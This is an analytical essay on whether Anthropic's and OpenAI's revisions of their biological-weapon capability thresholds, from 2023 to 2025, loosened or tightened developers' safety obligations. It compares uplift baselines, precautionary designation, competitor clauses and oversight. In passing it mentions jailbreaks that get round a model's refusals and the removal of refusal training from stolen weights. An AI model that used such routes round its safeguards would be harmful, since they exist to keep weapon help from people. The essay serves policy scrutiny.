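# Whether revisions of AI biological thresholds loosened or tightened developer obligations

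## How a biological threshold binds a developer, and how a revision can change that

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will have in place once a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and all nine cover biological weapons.

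A biological threshold is the level of capability at which a model's help with biological weapons calls for extra safeguards. Developers have revised these thresholds several times since 2023, and outside observers disagree about whether the revisions increased or reduced developers' obligations. They disagree partly because a threshold has two parts, and a revision can loosen one while tightening the other. The trigger defines when a model reaches the threshold, and the required safeguards are what the developer must do then.

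Biology was an early concern even though the models of the time were probably not much help with it. Very few people know how to make a biological weapon, and even fewer also want to. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues from this scarcity that a model able to stand in for an expert adviser would give the missing knowledge to anyone determined enough to seek it. The harm would also be a rare catastrophe, which a developer has to prevent because it cannot repair the damage afterwards. How close the danger is remains in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an OpenAI model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but it also reports that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stop most novices.

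### If a model can do X, the developer must do Y

A threshold's basic form is an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. The Carnegie Endowment essay gives a chemical and biological example. It considers a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model reaches the threshold when its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

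The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both conditions are necessary because anyone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

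Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, since the decisive experiment would have volunteers build a weapon. Developers use substitutes, mostly sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these very likely lacks the dangerous capability, but doing well doesn't prove that a model has it. A developer can allow for this uncertainty with a buffer, adding its protections when tests suggest that the capability is near instead of waiting for proof that it has arrived.

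As models improved, easy tests could no longer show that a model was below a threshold, and developers could not say whether it had reached one. Some turned to precautionary designation, treating a model as having reached a threshold because they could not rule it out. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that its model met the definition. This practice puts protections in place sooner, but it does not settle whether the model has reached the threshold or what evidence would let the developer drop the designation later.

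### Whose help, and compared with what

Frameworks measure danger as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with a stated set of other tools, called the baseline. In principle, uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the chance of success without it. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, found that the members' frameworks used slight variations on the idea of significant help to people with limited scientific training. Every company qualified the uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but none had an agreed measure for it, so the developer has to judge whether the uplift is large enough.

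The choice of baseline affects how much uplift a model appears to provide. Since April 2025, OpenAI's baseline has been the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023. Amazon compared its models with whatever else was publicly available. With a moving baseline, each new model is compared with what people can already do using last year's models, so its measured uplift can stay flat while the total help available keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this "shifting goalpost", but adds that a fixed year may prove too rigid as the wider risk changes.

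All the texts also distinguish novices, who have at most a basic technical background such as an undergraduate science degree, from experts, who have doctoral-level training in the relevant field. They likewise distinguish known threats, which already exist, from novel ones, which are new and possibly worse. Companies tend to pair novices with known threats in their lower threshold and experts with novel threats in their upper one. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the companies' wording, the lower thresholds are fairly similar, but the upper ones are much harder to reconcile.

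### Four questions for every revision

1. Would more or fewer models reach the threshold? This depends on the person, the threat, the baseline and the adjective. Microsoft, for example, grades "some assistance" to an expert with a known threat as medium, and a significant lowering of the barriers for a low-skilled person as critical. Changing one noun can therefore move the bar a long way.

2. Can an outsider tell when a model reaches it? With a fixed score, yes. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, committed itself to a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model passed 50% on a public coding benchmark. At the other end, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that Anthropic's policy, as of version 3.2, no longer names in advance the evaluations that would show that a model has passed a threshold.

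3. What must follow? A developer may bind itself to protections that it has described beforehand, or to protections that it will judge sufficient when the time comes. It may or may not promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

4. Who may decide otherwise? Someone inside the company always decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Some frameworks also have a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker protection. The Carnegie Endowment essay defends escape clauses of a similar kind, on the ground that careful developers would otherwise hand the lead to careless ones.

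### An invented example

The developer, test and figures in this example are hypothetical. In 2024 the developer publishes a rule. If a model scores 70 or more out of 100 on a fixed test of laboratory problem-solving, the developer will hold back release until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get forbidden help from it without success, and will protect the weights to a named security standard. In 2026 the developer rewrites the rule. An internal committee now receives the score, along with results from a small trial and interviews with biologists. If the committee cannot rule out that the model would meaningfully help novices, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold and applies whatever safeguards the committee finds adequate.

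For example, a model that scores 66 triggers no action under the old rule. Under the new rule, the committee looks at a trial in which 30 novices with the model and 30 with only a search engine attempt a harmless stand-in task. Nine succeed with the model and four without it, an uplift of 17 percentage points. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +37, so the result is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal of help. The committee cannot rule out the danger, so the model crosses the threshold. The committee then decides that a filter on the model's answers is adequate, and the developer releases the model two weeks later.

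| Model's score | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | No extra duty | Filter on answers |
| 74 | Outside testers, stronger security, no release until both are done | Filter on answers |

The revision made the threshold easier to reach but reduced what a developer must do after reaching it. The developer now has to do more than before for the model at 66 and less for a model at 74, so critics can fairly call the revision a tightening or a loosening, depending on which model they have in mind. But as models improve, more of them will land in the bottom row.

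An outsider with the test could have checked the 70, but could not rerun a committee's judgement. Changing the baseline could also lower the measured uplift without any change in the model. If the comparison group had last year's chatbot instead of the search engine, and seven of them succeeded, the uplift would fall to about 7 points.

A fixed score is not enough by itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes biological thresholds of this kind, based largely on expert scores. One was 55% on a composite of biology knowledge, biological reasoning and refusal of harmful requests, which most of the models in the study had already passed. A threshold that nearly every model has passed is easy to check but no longer distinguishes between models, and it binds a developer only if passing it triggers real protections.

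### Who judges the revisions

Three groups do most of the criticising, and they look at different things.

Raters score frameworks against a checklist and favor numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives only partial credit to a biological threshold from G42, an Abu Dhabi company, that refers to a person with "only introductory biology experience", because it names no specific score or study result that would trigger the protections. Such raters will tend to mark down any revision that replaces a test score with a judgement, regardless of how the safeguards change.

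Safety researchers care more about whether the developer would actually stop, and whether it keeps its earlier commitments. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes a strict view, arguing that development or deployment must halt until the protections exist, and that companies should act on the promises they would have made a few years ago. The post is about deceptive behaviour in models and doesn't mention biology, but the same standard applied to a biological threshold would count any later weakening as a breach.

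Biosecurity analysts ask whether a test measures anything an attacker lacks, and whether the model mainly helps beginners or people who already have training. Bengio and colleagues report continuing debate on the second question. For these analysts, a high score on a question set proves little, since knowledge does not supply a laboratory or materials. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly recommends that developers base their decisions on cumulative evidence from several kinds of test. This advice gives the Forum's own member companies more discretion, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the scientific argument holds up because no single test available today can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

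So the raters' and the biosecurity analysts' positions conflict. A number that outsiders can check is only loosely connected to real uplift. Evidence that comes closer takes judgement to interpret, and outsiders mostly cannot see how that judgement is made.

### Texts that a company could amend alone

Developers' frameworks began as voluntary commitments. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment essay described the early ones as experiments and prototypes with little outside oversight, and warned against expecting voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found no standardised external audits and very little outside checking of whether developers followed their own frameworks.

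The companies that decided how to apply these frameworks could also rewrite them. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviewed changes and made a recommendation. At G42, the executive leadership committee approved changes. None of the clauses that METR quotes gave a regulator or an outside auditor a veto, although laws in California and the European Union have since imposed some duties related to these documents.

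Some companies said that revisions could either loosen or tighten their requirements. Magic reserved the right to raise its score threshold if evidence emerged that more capable models were safe, and Microsoft wrote that it might remove existing requirements as well as add new ones as the science improved. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log that briefly describes what changed in each version of its policy and, for half of the versions, includes a marked-up comparison with the previous one. The log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and the last four took effect within about three months of one another.

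## Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite and the rating it lost

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a ninth version in July 2026, but the argument over vagueness goes back to the second, version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024. Shortly before that, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, had graded six companies. TIME reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, a "moderate" score, while none of the other five did better than "weak". After the rewrite, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score to 1.9. It complained that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions of dangerous capabilities and the protections against them with vague descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) still gave Anthropic the best mark for its safety framework,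 a D+.

SaferAI's complaint is valid for the biological protections but mostly not for the biological trigger, because Anthropic had never published a precise one. The precise trigger it dropped was for autonomy, meaning models that can copy themselves and gather resources without human help. The two triggers were often confused in the debate.

### What Anthropic committed to in 2023

Anthropic's first policy sorted its models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The baseline was what people could already do with sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic would judge the model's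 underlying ability, including whatever extra training could add for less than 1% of the original training cost, so teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests could not keep it below the threshold.

For biology, Anthropic planned to work out which attacks to worry about, then which model abilities would make them more likely, and finally which tests would give warning of those abilities. It was still working on this with outside biosecurity experts, had not published its first results, and warned that people disagreed about every part of the problem.

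Autonomy was a separate route to ASL-3 and the only one with a numerical threshold. A model reached ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of computer tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as a pass.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed to reach its ability if training methods had never improved. It would test after every fourfold increase and every three months, and it aimed for each test to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a test triggers at 1 unit and the danger begins at 6, a model just under 1 at one test could be just under 4 at the next, which would trigger the test before the model became dangerous. This works only if the sixfold gap is real, which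 for biology meant knowing how much effective compute separates a good score on a question set from real help with a weapon.

If a model tripped a test and the ASL-3 security measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training while it investigated. It could decide the test was too strict and write a new one, but the board had to approve the revised policy before training resumed.

### Which models would cross the threshold

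The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) covered any model that could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compared what these people could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. It assumed they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start.

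This wording left out some models that the 2023 policy could have covered. Under that policy, help to anybody counted if it raised the risk of catastrophe enough, and Anthropic expected the danger to come first from non-state attackers, some of whom have scientific training. A model that sped up a trained microbiologist's work but was no use to a beginner could have reached ASL-3 under the 2023 policy. It would not have crossed the 2024 threshold. One participant in a forum thread about the rewrite went through the thresholds one by one and raised this point, but otherwise didn't think the biological threshold was weaker.

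In other respects the threshold became broader. The weapon no longer had to be able to kill thousands. Anthropic froze the baseline at 2023, whereas under the first policy it could have moved a model down a level if dangerous information became easier to find. Under the appendix, help with any one of obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon was enough. But the policy's summary table describes helping to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, so a model that helped only with production would cross the threshold under the appendix's wording but not the table's.

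The bigger change was to the default. Under the first policy, a model stayed at ASL-2 until a test result triggered a higher level. Under version 2.0, once a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing, Anthropic had to make the case that it was well below the threshold or treat it as having crossed. Making the case meant mapping the likely routes to misuse and running tests showing that the model lacked the skills. Anthropic also had to show that testers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training, and to forecast informally how much better the model might do by the next round of testing. Anthropic noted that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk even though its models weren't demonstrably close to the threshold. The rule therefore tends to bring protections in early, as it did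 in May 2025.

### What an outsider could check

SaferAI illustrated its complaint with the autonomy threshold. Anthropic had turned the old 50% trigger into a checkpoint, at which it promised only to test further and speed up its preparations. The new threshold was for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic defined the second condition as roughly a thousandfold rise in effective training compute in one year, compared with the usual 35-fold. That is a much higher bar and would be hard for an outsider to check, but none of these changes concern biology.

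In the forum thread, one critic wrote that the old policy had tried to draw red lines with tests fixed in advance, and that Anthropic had replaced them with the personal judgement of Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the new Responsible Scaling Officer. The critic said staff would now design tests as they went along and send the results to an executive with a strong incentive to release. Another participant replied that the old policy had not fully specified any test either, and had not required Anthropic to design its tests before a training run.

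The critic agreed and withdrew the claim, but stood by a narrower one. In 2023 the "ifs" had at least aimed to be objective, because a score above a set mark required a response. Now they depended on an internal process that the policy barely described. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been judging the risk without fixed criteria all along, and was disappointed to see the practice written into the policy.

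The narrower claim is right for autonomy. For biology, Anthropic had not yet set a score that it could abandon. It had only made a promise about tests it hadn't finished. Once the tests were finished, a model that triggered one would have had to stop training unless the security measures were ready, and Anthropic could not have replaced the test without the board's approval. Under version 2.0, no single result would have required that halt. However, version 2.0 described the imagined attacker, how long they had and what else they could use in enough detail for outsiders to design a trial, which the 2023 definition did not. Anthropic kept its list of specific worrying capabilities private but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

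A different participant had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its rule. In an earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had called its autonomy test a "yellow line", meaning an early warning, but the participant read the 2023 policy as making that score the ASL-3 threshold. Then someone checked the appendix and found that the 50% mark applied to a kind of task, and that the five listed tasks were only placeholders. The accuser apologised and corrected the claim. This dispute was also about autonomy, and it suggests that the 50% mark was less precise than SaferAI made it sound, since close readers could disagree about what it was 50% of.

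### Anthropic's case for more room

Anthropic had broken its own rules in small ways during the first year. Anthropic disclosed four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- In some tests it left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
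- In one domain, which it didn't name, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

The company judged the risk minimal in every case. An Anthropic researcher said in the thread that the tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but that the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) concludes from these lapses that the company needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. One result was that the interval between full rounds of tests doubled from three months to six. A three-day delay is a poor reason for this change, but Anthropic also had a better one, because the quarterly schedule had pushed its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them.

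The fourfold compute rule stayed, so a big jump in capability would still require a full round of testing. But Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a round was due, which is looser than setting a date. One participant thought a six-month interval was fine for the time being but would become uncomfortable once models were close to danger and improving fast. At that point, a clean result from months earlier is weak evidence about the model on sale.

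Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support a precise figure, which is hard to dispute for biology in particular. The buffer looked like an engineering margin, but nobody could measure it. Anthropic also argued more broadly that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger far too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These arguments justify flexibility about when a model has reached a threshold much more than flexibility about what the company then has to do.

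### What crossing required

The biological threshold led to the ASL-3 protections, so here SaferAI's criticism applies to biology in full.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts trying to get dangerous help | Must fail; Anthropic expected at least many dozens of hours per subject | No set hours, level of access or pass mark |
| Help that counts as too much | Significantly enables catastrophic misuse | Greatly increases an attacker's ability, relative to other available tools |
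| Theft of the weights by a state | Must come at significant expense | Out of scope if the state specifically targets Anthropic |
| Records of use | At least 30 days | Whatever is necessary |
| Deadline for defining ASL-4 | Before training goes further | Before release |

The rewrite changed what counts as too much help. Anthropic fixed the baseline for its trigger at 2023, but measured its safeguards against whatever other tools were available, and nothing in the wording excludes rival models. If a competitor's chatbot already gives a certain kind of help, Anthropic's could give the same help without greatly increasing anyone's ability, and its safeguards would still pass. In 2023, Anthropic had left other companies' models out of its threshold's baseline to avoid a race to the bottom, and had said that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

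On the day of the rewrite, Anthropic published a detailed account of the protections it planned. It would control who got access, screen prompts and answers as they appeared, run slower checks on conversations afterwards, and quickly patch jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). It labelled all of this non-binding, so outsiders had no way to hold it to the plan.

There is a decent case for the looser security standard, since a developer that names its measures years ahead may have to spend money on the wrong ones. One participant in the thread first called the new standard too vague but later concluded that fixed commitments would waste resources, while adding that strong versions of looser commitments need outside auditors. Another pointed out that version 2.0 was clearer than its predecessor about whom Anthropic had to defend against, from criminal hackers to its own employees.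 Anthropic also expected the standard to require 5–10% of its staff.

The October 2024 rewrite made some duties stricter. If Anthropic could not protect a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, even with temporary measures, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. The first policy had only required executives to meet and consider deletion. The rewrite also kept Anthropic's promise not to train an equally or more capable model until the security standard was in place. The temporary measures were the weak point. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve them if they gave the same assurance as the ASL-3 safeguards, but a participant noticed that they had no deadline, so Anthropic could keep selling a model under them more or less indefinitely.

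### Who could decide otherwise

Those two executives also had the final word on whether a model was below the threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a release, but didn't need their consent. A participant defended the arrangement on the grounds that the executives receive a report that already makes the case for the model being below the threshold, so they can only add a veto. The critic of the "ifs" also accepted this point. It is a fair reading of the procedure, but the people who write the report work for the executives who receive it.

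Version 2.0 added an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, but not of whether its judgements were right. When participants asked for auditors who could assess those judgements, an Anthropic employee answered that no outside body was yet able to do so. A METR staff member replied that METR did lack capacity, but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck.

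The clearest loosening is in a footnote. Under the first policy, Anthropic envisaged substantially relaxing its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

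This competitor clause covered the biological threshold as well as the others. When Anthropic replaced the policy again in February 2026, an employee argued in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. That fairly describes version 2.0, but the 2023 emergency clause was much narrower, and ordinary carelessness by a competitor would hardly have triggered it.

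## OpenAI's April 2025 rewording of the "High" biological level

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, six months after Anthropic's version 2.0. Neither OpenAI version sets a numerical threshold for the biological levels, so SaferAI's criticism that Anthropic had removed a measurable threshold does not apply here. The changes concern who the model has to help, what it has to help them make, and what they could have done without it.

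OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in a single category covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A Low model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only High and Critical, and applies them to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research, partly because it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.

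### Where each kind of help went

| Who gets help, and with what | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert, with a known threat | Medium | No level |
| An expert, with a novel threat | High | No level, unless the threat is highly dangerous |
| An expert, with a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| Someone with basic training | High, for any threat | High, for known biological or chemical threats |
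| Anyone at all, with a known threat | Critical | High |
| Nobody: the model does all the work itself, using laboratory equipment | Critical | Critical, for biological threats only |

In 2023, "basic training" meant something like an introductory undergraduate biology course. The 2025 wording instead refers to "novices", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is much the same group. It also covers only known threats, but this excludes very little, because a model that could help a novice create a new threat could almost certainly help one create an existing threat.

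Under OpenAI's 2023 definitions, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone, with or without training, to create a known threat, and OpenAI could not develop a Critical model further until safeguards had reduced the risk. The 2025 text still uses the word "anyone" but has no separate provision for untrained people. A model that helps them also helps novices, so it counts as High, and OpenAI may continue developing it. This is the clearest loosening in the new definitions, and it has attracted little comment.

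In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the two remaining levels are High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. Most of the table follows this distinction, placing help for novices with known threats under High and help for experts with novel threats under Critical. But OpenAI removed novel threats from High without extending Critical to cover all of them. Critical still requires a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control. Help with a less dangerous novel threat now falls between the two levels.

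OpenAI wrote that it removed the Low and Medium levels because neither had played a part in its operations. That is nearly true, since reaching Medium triggered no duty, but Medium was the highest level of remaining risk at which OpenAI could release a model. In his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that every decent model would be at least Medium by then, but he was sorry to lose a scale that had let outsiders discuss how far along a model was. He also warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's change log. The log's entry on capability levels covers the removal of Low and Medium, but not the branches that OpenAI removed from High and Critical.

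### A baseline that stays in 2021

The new definition of High requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which OpenAI measures against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT and so excludes modern chatbots, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes some.

Suppose that 4 novices in 100 could complete some harmless stand-in task with the tools of 2021, and that each year's best model raises the number by 6, to 10, 16, 22 and then 28. Each model's 6-point gain over its predecessor looks unremarkable, but the gains over 2021 are 6, 12, 18 and 24 points, and if the steady increase continues, they will eventually reach whatever level OpenAI counts as "meaningful".

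A model that browses the web in 2025 can pass on information put online since 2021, including things a patient novice could by then have found with a search engine. All of this counts as the model's help, so a model could get closer to High over time without becoming more intelligent.

OpenAI also used 2021 in deciding which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using only existing tools, for example those of 2021. Biology would therefore not drop out of the framework if a rival's chatbot made the danger common.

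OpenAI could have chosen a baseline year other than 2021 for biology, as it did for AI research. For models that speed up AI research, it defines High relative to what its own researchers could do in 2024. Mowshowitz pointed out that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to that threshold. By the same reasoning, a 2024 baseline for biology would have put High much further away.

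Fixing the baseline year doesn't provide a measurement of that baseline. Researchers can bar volunteers from using chatbots, but they can't easily limit them to the internet as it was in 2021.

### Whether the rewording lowered the bar

One could argue that OpenAI made the High level easier to reach. No well-known critic seems to have made this argument about the biological level, so it rests on OpenAI's wording. Mowshowitz came closest, writing that OpenAI had "strengthened" the biological and chemical thresholds and that the definitions now made more sense, but he didn't say which words he meant.

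The argument depends on what the 2023 text meant. Its High level required "meaningfully improved assistance" but gave no date for the comparison. The closest it came to a baseline was the phrase "existing resources" in the definition of Low. If OpenAI meant whatever existed on the day of the test, the baseline would have risen every year, and models would have had to provide more help to reach High. In that case, fixing the baseline at 2021 makes High easier to reach, and the difference grows each year.

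If OpenAI meant textbooks and search engines, the two examples it gave, then the 2021 baseline is about the same as the old one. This second reading fits the examples better. On either reading, though, OpenAI can no longer argue that its model adds little to what other chatbots already offer, at least when it decides whether the model has reached High. So for novices, I would say the main change since 2023 is that the bar can no longer rise as other chatbots improve, rather than that it is lower.

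### What experts lost, or gained

The rewording loosened the threshold for help given to experts. In 2023 OpenAI put help with any novel threat under High, reasoning that a weak novel threat is an early sign that catastrophic ones are coming, and that defences such as vaccines are poor or missing for new threats. Help for experts therefore counted as Medium for known threats, High for weak novel threats and Critical for the worst novel threats. The 2025 version keeps only the Critical level for experts. A model could get steadily better at helping a trained biologist and reach no level until it enabled something on the scale of a new pandemic agent.

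The reply is that the lower rungs rarely matter, because a model that can help an expert invent something would usually have helped novices with known threats already, and so would already be High. This is plausible if models become able to help novices first. But they may well help experts first, because a trained person can check a model's mistakes and has the laboratory skills it can't supply. OpenAI's tests of its next big release give some evidence on which comes first.

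### How many novices?

OpenAI's definition also doesn't say what share of novices a model must enable to reach High. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on his AI Lab Watch blog, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that it isn't clear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. If a million people had the relevant background, the number of newly capable people could be a hundred or a million, depending on the reading, and a developer could apply either reading in good faith.

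Unlike the Carnegie Endowment's example and Anthropic's 2024 threshold, OpenAI's definition doesn't mention the novice's time or funding. Someone designing a trial of OpenAI's threshold would know who to recruit and which tools to give the control group, but not how long to let participants work or how many successes should cause alarm.

Stein-Perlman thought the new framework was clearly better than the old one, and he found its cyber threshold more worrying than its biological one. He also objected that OpenAI didn't mention adding a buffer to its test results, which a developer has to do to rule a capability out. OpenAI described those results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

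Instead of a buffer, OpenAI uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores alongside other evidence, then either decides whether the model has reached the level or asks for a deeper study by experts.

### The warning of June 2025

Two months after the rewording, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected coming models to reach High. It said that o3, its best reasoning model at the time, was still below that level. Since o3 had outscored most virologists at troubleshooting, beating experts on test questions was evidently not enough to reach High. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and could not definitively predict misuse.

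Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach the "High" level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that the company's stated goal for its protections was "near perfection".

OpenAI's announcement relied on the April definition of High, which no longer covered experts. The company still warned that models could assist highly skilled people, as well as help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats.

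### What OpenAI knew about ChatGPT agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, which meant it needed safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the tests, most of which used a version of the model without refusal training.

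| Test | ChatGPT agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models | Even the older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Still below the median PhD scientist, at 42% |
| Know-how that usually comes from hands-on work | Above 63%, the 80th percentile of PhD experts | Earlier models had also passed 63%; none beat the experts' consensus score of 80% |
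| Ten hard questions needing a literature search | 4 right | o3 averaged 1.5 |

None of these results shows a large improvement. The last row has the biggest gain, but it is weak evidence. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that ran the test, picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a new model with different weaknesses would tend to look better. The test also had only ten questions, so four right answers are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

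The experts who used the model were more impressed. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours trying to misuse it and found that it could combine several parts of a task that earlier models had handled one at a time. OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts work with it for three to five hours each, and they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10.

The seven experts thought the model would most benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. Undergraduates would still need practical skills. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's time and thousands of dollars. Among beginners, the experts worried most about those who were resourceful and persistent.

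These findings count against the reassuring reply about experts, because the help seems to have reached trained people before novices. They don't show that the deleted branch would have covered this model, though. Specialists from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, tested whether the model could help design new threats. They found that it summarised the published literature well but gave no significant uplift beyond existing resources in designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

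OpenAI's threat model for its July 2025 release had two pathways. The first was novices with known threats, which OpenAI called the "threshold of record" for High. The second was experts with known threats, which outside specialists had identified as a further concern. OpenAI put protections in place against both before launch. The second pathway is close to the old Medium level, which had triggered no obligations, so in practice OpenAI did more to guard against misuse by experts than the 2023 text had required. It did this by choice, however, and the definition of High still leaves experts out.

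### What OpenAI lacked

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The reported tests could not have provided such evidence, because they compared the model with PhD scientists and earlier models, and none compared novices who had the model with novices who had only the tools of 2021. In June, OpenAI had said it was still investing in laboratory studies of novices performing harmless tasks.

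OpenAI called severe biological harm its "defined threshold" for High, but the April definition requires only that novices become able to create known threats. That is a lower bar than causing severe harm, which OpenAI elsewhere defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Measuring evidence against the higher bar makes it easier for a company to say that the evidence falls short.

OpenAI justified the designation by arguing that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, that the new one was slightly better, and that a series of steps that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning depends on a fixed baseline, since small steps add up only when models are compared with a set point in the past.

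Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Fortune (2025) that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model enabled a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

### Two readings of precaution

On the generous reading, OpenAI put its protections in place early, without waiting for an attack or for a trial that might have taken many months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, took this view in *Risky Business*, calling the classification a significant step and the approach one that put safety first. The designation also served the same purpose as the missing buffer, since OpenAI applied it to a model whose scores did not prove it had reached the High level.

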